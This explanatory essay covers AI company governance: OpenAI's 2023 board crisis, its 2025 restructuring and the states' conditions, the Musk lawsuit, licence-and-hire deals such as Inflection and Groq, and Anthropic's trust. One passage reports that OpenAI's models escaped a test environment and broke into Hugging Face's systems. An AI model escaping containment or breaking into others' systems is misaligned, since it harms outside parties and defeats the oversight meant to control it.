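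Others see a botched decision that the company rightly reversed. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever's deposition damages the board's case even more. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had relied on Murati for claims about how Altman had left an earlier job and whether Altman had tried to avoid a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. He said he had not checked either claim with the other people involved because it "didn't occur to" him.

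All of this counts against how the board dismissed Altman, but much less against its decision to do so. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that WilmerHale also found the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately, and that Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith. The dismissal was not mandatory, but that does not make it wrong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He was assuming that Musk's allegations were true, but the principle hardly depends on them. Safety could still have been relevant to a dispute about candour, because a board cannot judge whether a company's work is safe if it cannot find out what the company is doing.

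WilmerHale's review also has limits. OpenAI published only the summary, and the committee overseeing it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

The third view is that the staff acted as a legitimate check on four people who were about to wreck the company. Employees saw Altman at work, whereas Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Pachocki and others resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the board knew little about them. He voted to bring Altman back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and said he had not been worried about his own shares. On the stand, he defended the idea that OpenAI's mission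 mattered more than its structure.

The staff's role as a check on the board is harder to defend because they did not know the case against Altman and had a great deal of money at stake. They had a one-sentence explanation from the board and telephone calls from the men it had removed. They had also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their money in the company.

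On balance, the board had a serious complaint but investigated it badly. Its dependence on Microsoft and the staff then forced it to reverse Altman's removal before anyone had established whether the complaint was true. Both the removal and the return fell short as governance. The board followed its own rules when it removed Altman, but it didn't give him a hearing and explained almost nothing to anyone else. The settlement provided for a review, but by then Altman was back in office, and Microsoft, which had no vote, had helped screen the directors who would oversee the review.

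### What preparation might have changed

The simplest improvement would have been for the directors to check the memo. Sutskever had named people they might want to interview, but he knew of no director who had discussed interviewing them. An outside law firm could have questioned these people in a few weeks. The directors would then have had evidence to show Shear, Microsoft and the staff, or might have found that their case was weaker than they thought.

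The inquiry was difficult to keep secret, because every interview made it more likely that Altman would hear of it and rally his supporters, as he did within hours of his dismissal. The board could have put him on paid leave while the lawyers worked, which would have been easier to explain to employees than a sudden dismissal. He could still have organised resistance from home, but he would have been resisting an investigation rather than a dismissal.

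The directors needed to take the most care over Murati's position, because she had supplied the evidence and was supposed to run the company. She got less than a day's notice and changed sides over the weekend. Without a firm commitment from her, the directors had no plan for the following week. They could also have waited until the employees had sold their shares, or got the buyers to confirm that the sale would go ahead under a new chief executive. Microsoft's first statement suggests that it might have accepted Murati if she had kept the staff together. Nadella complained that he could not get a clear account of why the directors had acted, even when he spoke to them.

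None of this would have reduced OpenAI's reliance on a single supplier. Doing so would have required years of work before the crisis, and terms that kept Microsoft from recruiting OpenAI's staff during a leadership dispute. The reforms of March 2024 dealt mainly with the flow of information and the make-up of the board. They added three directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission. Altman also regained his board seat. The staff remained as free to leave as before, but OpenAI later began to buy computing power from several companies, including Amazon. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that this had made the company more resilient.

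## OpenAI's change of legal form and the Musk lawsuit

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 sat on the board of a charity that had full legal control of OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff, campaigned against the plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

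### From the first plan to the recapitalisation

OpenAI's main argument for restructuring was about money. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman said that making its services widely available would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported that OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because a nonprofit was in charge. Those who did invest set deadlines for the restructuring. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that a funding round led by the Japanese group SoftBank required OpenAI to complete it by the end of 2025.

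Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, replied that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. He is probably right, since few investors count on such returns. But investors could accept the cap and still not want to depend on directors who were free to ignore their interests. The deadlines are weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice, because it had agreed to them.

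In February 2025 Elon Musk led a group of investors who offered a reported $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. The bid was awkward for OpenAI because a charity should get fair value for what it gives up, and press reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake in the new company at about $30 billion. The board still had good grounds to refuse, since its duty was to the mission and Musk owned a competitor, xAI. Days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile takeover.

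On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan for an independent company and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

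OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it in return for a stake worth about $135 billion and new terms for the partnership. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but the new terms dropped that exclusion.

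Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the business, plus all profits above the caps. It now owns 26%, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and has a warrant (a right to receive more shares later) that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but far worse if OpenAI captures much of the value of AGI. Obsolete argues that investors would hardly have pushed to remove the caps if they never expected to reach them.

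### The states' conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI signed on 27 October. The table lists the main ones. Its last column mostly follows a review that Not For Private Gain (2026) published in September.

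| Subject | What the memorandum requires | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and can remove them, as long as it holds the Class N stock | It still holds the stock |
| Foundation's consent | Written approval before the company changes its mission, sells material assets or creates most kinds of new shares that vote on directors | No known breach |
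| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter; critics question the practice |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release; its chair stays off the company's board | It has formally requested two delays |
| Foundation-only directors | One more besides the committee's chair within a year | The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September |
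| Independent directors | A majority of the company's board, which itself judges who is independent | Disputed |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | No public sign of oversight staff |
| Public report | At least once a year | None by early September |
| Notice to the state | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | No known case |

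The rule on safety decisions goes furthest beyond ordinary law. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's directors would be free to weigh profit against the mission, as a PBC's directors normally are, unless the company's charter said otherwise. The charter now rules this out, but only for "safety and security issues", which neither it nor the memorandum defines. The rule clearly covers a decision to hold back a model that can write dangerous malware. It probably doesn't cover lobbying against a safety law, and it may or may not cover a military contract. The board resolution of September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers might settle some of this, but OpenAI has not published it.

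The notice period gives California warning of a change of control but no express veto. If Bonta disliked a proposed change, he would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it sets no penalties for a breach. However, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

### How the Class N stock works

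OpenAI separated the right to appoint directors from the ownership of ordinary shares. Only the Foundation holds Class N stock, which carries that right, so it appoints every director no matter who owns the ordinary shares. At the recapitalisation, the Foundation also held 26% of the ordinary equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If ordinary shares had elected the board by simple majority, Microsoft and the other holders could have combined their 74% to fill every seat. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust a comparable right to appoint directors.

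Shareholders can, however, remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter requires a two-thirds vote for this, and shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, and all shares counted equally, Microsoft would need nearly 40 percentage points from the other investors and employees, or about 84% of their combined shares. With that support, the shareholders could remove three of the company's nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

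Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. That is correct, but the Foundation would then have no votes to cast against a removal. Its board could also decide to give up the Class N stock itself. That would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get its 21 days' notice.

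The 26% stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to spend as the company grows. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed and could influence the safety committee's decisions about whether to release a model.

In 2023, the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. Axios noted that a future board could in theory dismiss him again. It would still have to persuade employees and suppliers to stay.

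### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed the states' 20 conditions and judged that OpenAI had met five. It presumed that OpenAI had met eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and listed three as potentially breached. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. Nobody outside OpenAI and the two states can tell, for example, whether the required meetings with the attorneys general have taken place.

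Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was appointed a few days later, seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum had said that a "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. On a strict reading, an existing director should therefore have left the company's board. Delaware had asked only for two directors who serve solely on the Foundation's board, which OpenAI now has. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published about a year after the deal, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. Appointing him was arguably better than moving an existing director, since Not For Private Gain had itself asked for someone new with relevant expertise.

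Christiano and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, nine of the 11 voters would be deciding about themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because knowing too little about the company hampered the 2023 board. But Kolter already attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives its papers, so directors can be well informed without holding both seats. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) says OpenAI did not answer its questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

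Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026 is some evidence against this. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He also said that nobody had resisted. But he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee was worried.

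The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs, and it found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". His description of the Foundation leaves out its committee's power to overrule the company on safety.

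The directors' business interests are another weakness. *OpenAI Report Card* says that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise his judgment, and several board members have such interests themselves. These ties do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

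Some of the criticism is less convincing. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but Not For Private Gain says the promise to keep the mission unchanged has been met. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not necessarily breach the memorandum.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. His central claim was that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by building a commercial company. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient may legally own the property but must use it for that purpose. Musk said his dealings with the two men when they set up OpenAI had created a trust. He also accused them of unjustly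 enriching themselves and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

Musk lost because he sued too late, which had little to do with OpenAI's change of legal form. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had missed a three-year time limit. They deliberated for two hours after three weeks of testimony. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

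The court therefore never decided whether a charitable trust had existed, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. OpenAI won without having to show that it had kept its founders' promises, and the verdict is not an endorsement of the recapitalisation. The evidence that came out at the trial does not amount to a finding against OpenAI either.

On the day of the verdict, Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. Even if Musk won an appeal about timing, the court would probably send the case back to the lower court for further proceedings rather than rule that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

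### Who can enforce the mission

Musk claimed rights of his own, based on what he had given and been promised. Most of the people OpenAI is meant to benefit have no such claim and generally cannot sue. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, even if incorporated in another state.

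The attorneys general can enforce the mission only where the charity has power. When the nonprofit managed the whole business, they could in principle question any decision that betrayed its purpose. They can now question how the Foundation appoints directors, gives its consent and supervises safety, but have much less say over the rest of the business. In return, California has a list of specific promises, as well as meetings with Foundation directors twice a year and with the company's senior managers every quarter. It is easier to prove that OpenAI has broken a specific promise, such as one to publish a report, than that it has failed to benefit humanity.

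Both attorneys general are also elected politicians. The memorandum opens by praising OpenAI for thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, which has no bearing on whether the new structure serves the mission. OpenAI executives had suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way, although Altman later said he had told Bonta it would not make that threat. Obsolete stresses that the attorneys general could have blocked the change but chose not to. They did use that power as leverage, and without them the nonprofit would probably have lost control altogether.

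Bonta agreed not to object only on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. His office has told Bracy and Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, that it is investigating the company. *OpenAI Report Card* says the office is also investigating the Hugging Face attack.

### What a share listing would change

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork to go public. Bracy and Aguilar thought the listing could value the company at as much as $1 trillion, and said OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a US charity of this kind to go public. In September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

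A listing would normally dilute the Foundation's stake without changing its Class N rights. If new shares made up a tenth of the total, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 23.4% and Microsoft's 27% to 24.3%. The Foundation would still appoint every director, but it would have a smaller share of the votes with which to oppose a director's removal. It could also sell shares more easily to fund its charitable work and reduce its dependence on OpenAI's success.

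A stock market listing would let shareholders with much smaller stakes sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. They now need a 2% holding, which was worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, but after a listing $2 million worth of shares would be enough. A shareholder who cared about the mission could sue, but so could one who thought the directors were sacrificing too much profit for it.

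A listing should also make more of the arrangement public, because companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the rights attached to those shares and the main risks. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its governance. Bracy and Aguilar fear that the commission will do the opposite, since it has proposed lighter disclosure rules for the largest listings.

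Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's powers will survive the listing. To weaken the Class N rights, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval and have to give California 21 days' notice. Unless the boards change first, nine of the 11 people deciding whether to approve would also be directors of the company seeking approval.

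## Taking over a company by hiring its staff and licensing its technology

The OpenAI Foundation must approve any sale of OpenAI's material assets, but it cannot veto an employee's resignation. A rival can exploit this gap by hiring the company's staff and licensing its technology, while leaving the company with its owners. In November 2023, Microsoft was ready to hire most of OpenAI's staff. In March 2024, it hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a much smaller developer.

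### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who was on Microsoft's board. Their stated aim was "creating a personal AI for everyone". Inflection trained its own models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. The company raised $1.3 billion that year at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

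On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft was to pay Inflection $650 million, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reported that about $620 million was for the technology licence and $30 million was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

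The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision under British merger law, describes the contracts but leaves out the sums. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit and agreed that some of the staff it had hired from Inflection would temporarily give the company the technical support it needed to use its own technology.

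Hoffman wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome", according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. Hu and Varghese of Reuters reported that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had invested. At that rate, the $620 million fee would cover only about $413 million of investment. Either Inflection had other money to distribute, or some investors received a lower return.

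Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running, but in August 2024 it said it would limit free users' messages to save computing power. By then, the team that had wanted to build a personal AI for everyone was working on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

### How such a deal avoids a vote, a review and a charter

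Shareholders of a Delaware company normally vote on a merger, or on a sale of all or substantially all of its assets. A licence-and-hire deal is not a merger, and the company still owns its patents, code and model weights after licensing them, so its directors can argue that they have not sold its assets. The engineers' move is not a sale either, because they resign and sign contracts with a new employer. Inflection's investors did have to agree to the waiver, but a buyer can usually pay investors to agree.

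This kind of deal may also avoid merger notice. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies of acquisitions above a certain size, and usually to wait before completing them. A buyer that takes no shares and only a non-exclusive licence can argue that it has acquired nothing it needs to report. The agencies can still investigate later, but by then the staff have moved to the buyer.

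A charter is the easiest safeguard to avoid, because it binds the company and its directors but not the buyer or the employees who leave. If the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a court will probably defer to its directors when they approve the licence, as one did in the MPower case. The directors must still weigh the public benefit afterwards, but the company will have hardly anyone left to build anything. Special shares have the same weakness. A trust or foundation may still be able to appoint every director of the old company, but it has no say over who manages the researchers at the new one.

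### The British decision

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. Each employee had decided individually whether to accept its offer, it had not required a minimum number to join, and some had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned Pi and could decide what to do with it. Microsoft said it had only hired people in a competitive labour market and taken a licence so that those people could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

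British law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so the CMA looked at what the deal achieved rather than its legal form. It decided that Microsoft had got more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, because the team arrived with shared know-how and established ways of working and could continue its plans for consumer products. The CMA also noted that Microsoft had made its job offers conditional on first getting the waiver, which makes it harder to describe the move as a series of individual resignations.

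The CMA said that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without a licence. AI models go out of date quickly, so intellectual property is worth little without people who can develop it.

The CMA still needed to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's British turnover was too small, so the CMA relied on a test that requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some product or service. It measured shares by visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Together, ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi had 60–70% of visits to a selection of chatbots in Britain. Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each, so the deal would have failed the test on this measure if ChatGPT had not been counted.

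The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth among 14 chatbots, and Pi's traffic had barely grown while many rivals' traffic had grown. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection had only recently begun to offer its models to businesses.

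Clearing a merger because the target is a weak competitor makes sense under competition law, but it does little to protect the target's mission. A developer with excellent safeguards but few users would also be a weak competitor, so the CMA could allow another company to hire away its whole team for the same reason.

### Windsurf and Scale AI

Other companies soon varied the arrangement. In July 2025 OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI tools for programmers, fell through. Google then bought a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its employees, without taking a stake (Asianet Newsable, *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*). Another AI company, Cognition, bought what was left. Within days, Windsurf's original leaders no longer ran it and its staff worked for two different companies, although no single buyer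 had taken over the whole business.

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a leading position in Meta's superintelligence lab. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* gives the price as $15 billion, which is very high for a minority stake. Unlike a pure licence-and-hire deal, this one gave Meta a large stake in the company Wang had left.

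### What US authorities have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, was already examining Microsoft's deal with Inflection when the CMA cleared it, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cleared of Antitrust Concerns by UK Watchdog Over Inflection AI Ties*. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to look at whether companies used such deals to get around merger review. CNA noted that no regulator had yet unwound such a deal. Ferguson said no single rule determined when hiring a team becomes an acquisition that companies must report, and that the agency might issue guidance (Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026)).

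Ferguson blamed the Biden administration's aggressive antitrust enforcement for making the practice more common. That enforcement may explain why Microsoft structured the Inflection deal as it did. But the Windsurf deal, the Scale AI deal and the largest such deal all came after that administration left office.

On Christmas Eve 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia paid $17 billion for a licence it described as non-exclusive, and committed another $3 billion in shares to Groq employees who joined it. The US Justice Department is reportedly examining whether the companies chose this structure to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia has received a formal request for information, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq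 AI Deal*. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq still operates as a separate company (Free Press Journal, *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*).

On 2 October 2026 two former Groq engineers sued the company's directors in Delaware. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* sets out their claims. The engineers argue that Groq in effect sold nearly all its assets, so section 271 of Delaware's corporation law required a shareholder vote. They say the board looked for other bidders only after the technology and engineers had gone, and that none of the 36 parties it contacted then made a compelling offer. They also claim that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, negotiated with Nvidia while discussing his own job and pay there.

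Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal was exceptionally valuable for its investors and employees, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, agrees that the deal looks like a merger in substance, but is less convinced that outside shareholders lost out. Buyers often pay key employees extra in ordinary acquisitions too.

For a company with a mission, the claim about the vote matters most. PBCs are exempt from the Revlon duty but not from section 271. If the court treats a licence combined with mass hiring as a sale of substantially all assets, their shareholders will get a vote on these deals. The vote would protect the mission only if enough shareholders cared about it to turn down a lot of money from the buyer.

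### China's reversal of the Manus purchase

Meta acquired Manus outright, as Google had acquired DeepMind, but the deal shows how a state can intervene after a company's staff and technology have begun to move. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025, reportedly for about $2 billion.

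Chinese authorities soon began investigating whether the deal had broken laws on export controls and technology transfer (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). They based their final decision on a different power, the security review of foreign investment. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the office in charge of these reviews had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel it.

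Meta, an American company, had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). Manus was registered in Singapore, but it had Chinese founders and investors and its technology came from China, which probably gave Beijing more leverage than the registration suggested. The United States also tries to keep advanced technology from its rivals, but China gave little explanation for its decision. The officials quoted in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, said that the review had followed the law but did not say what danger the purchase posed.

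The companies complied in stages. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other former shareholders had bought the company back. Manus told some users to save their work before it deleted data they had created since Meta's purchase. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge.

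Meta could return the shares, give up its access to Manus's systems and let the team go. But it had begun to integrate the team and technology before the order, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Meta's engineers would still remember what they had seen, and outsiders would struggle to prove that Meta had kept no copy of the code. Manus has nonetheless recovered well enough to raise more than $500 million from investors.

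Reversing the Inflection deal would have been harder than reversing the Manus deal. Manus was still a working company with its founders and product, but Inflection's founders had become Microsoft executives and the company had a new business. A court can cancel a licence or order a company to repay money, but it will not normally order engineers to return to a former employer.

The reversal also did not restore the position Manus's founders had chosen. They had moved the company out of China, but by June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated there, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The Chinese state was able to decide who could own Manus without buying it.

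### Freedom to leave and the promises left behind

Microsoft's strongest defence of its deal with Inflection is that employees should be free to change jobs. This freedom also protects safety, because researchers who think their employer is breaking its promises can leave or threaten to, and a charter that tied them to the company would remove that check. But Inflection also licensed its technology to Microsoft and sold Microsoft a waiver of its right to sue. Its employees' freedom to resign required neither, and its directors could have refused or asked for different terms.

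Inflection's investors may have had little reason to refuse the deal, since the company was struggling. Microsoft argued that subscriptions to Pi would probably not have paid for new models, and the CMA thought Inflection would have found it hard to win customers from its rivals. Without the deal, the team might have broken up anyway, and the investors might have received less. The Decoder called the deal a covert takeover and thought the licence fee excessive for models that could not compete with the best. The fee makes more sense if Microsoft was paying for the team, but the deal could still have been a rescue. Groq is harder to describe as a failing company, since investors valued even what remained of it at $3.5 billion, according to the lawsuit.

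These deals could make a company's safeguards ineffective, as critics charge, but what happened at Inflection is weak evidence that they have done so thus far. Its team kept working on consumer AI at Microsoft, and its mission of "personal AI for everyone" was too vague to rule that out. The same contracts would do much more damage at a developer whose charter restricted military use or gave an independent body power over safety, because the buyer could take the people and the technology without accepting either restriction.

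The best time to prevent this is before the company signs. Its directors could grant the licence only if the buyer accepts the same limits on use, or outside audits. The company's charter could also require an independent body's approval for any broad licence or hiring waiver, as well as for any sale. Such a rule would work only if the buyer still needed the company's permission, and Microsoft already had its licence from OpenAI by November 2023.

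## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven people founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but choose some of its directors. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing it rewrote its share structure, which changed what the trust controls and who can overrule it.

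### The shares and the trustees

PBC status does not determine who a company's directors are. Anthropic supplemented it with a special class of shares, Class T, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The number depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust now holds one Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors.

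Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
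| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| A | The public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to work through the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can also stop company decisions.

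The trust is supposed to have five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it, so the company has some say over who supervises it. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Bernanke had joined in July and Stubbs had just been appointed, so half the trustees were new when Anthropic was about to list its shares.

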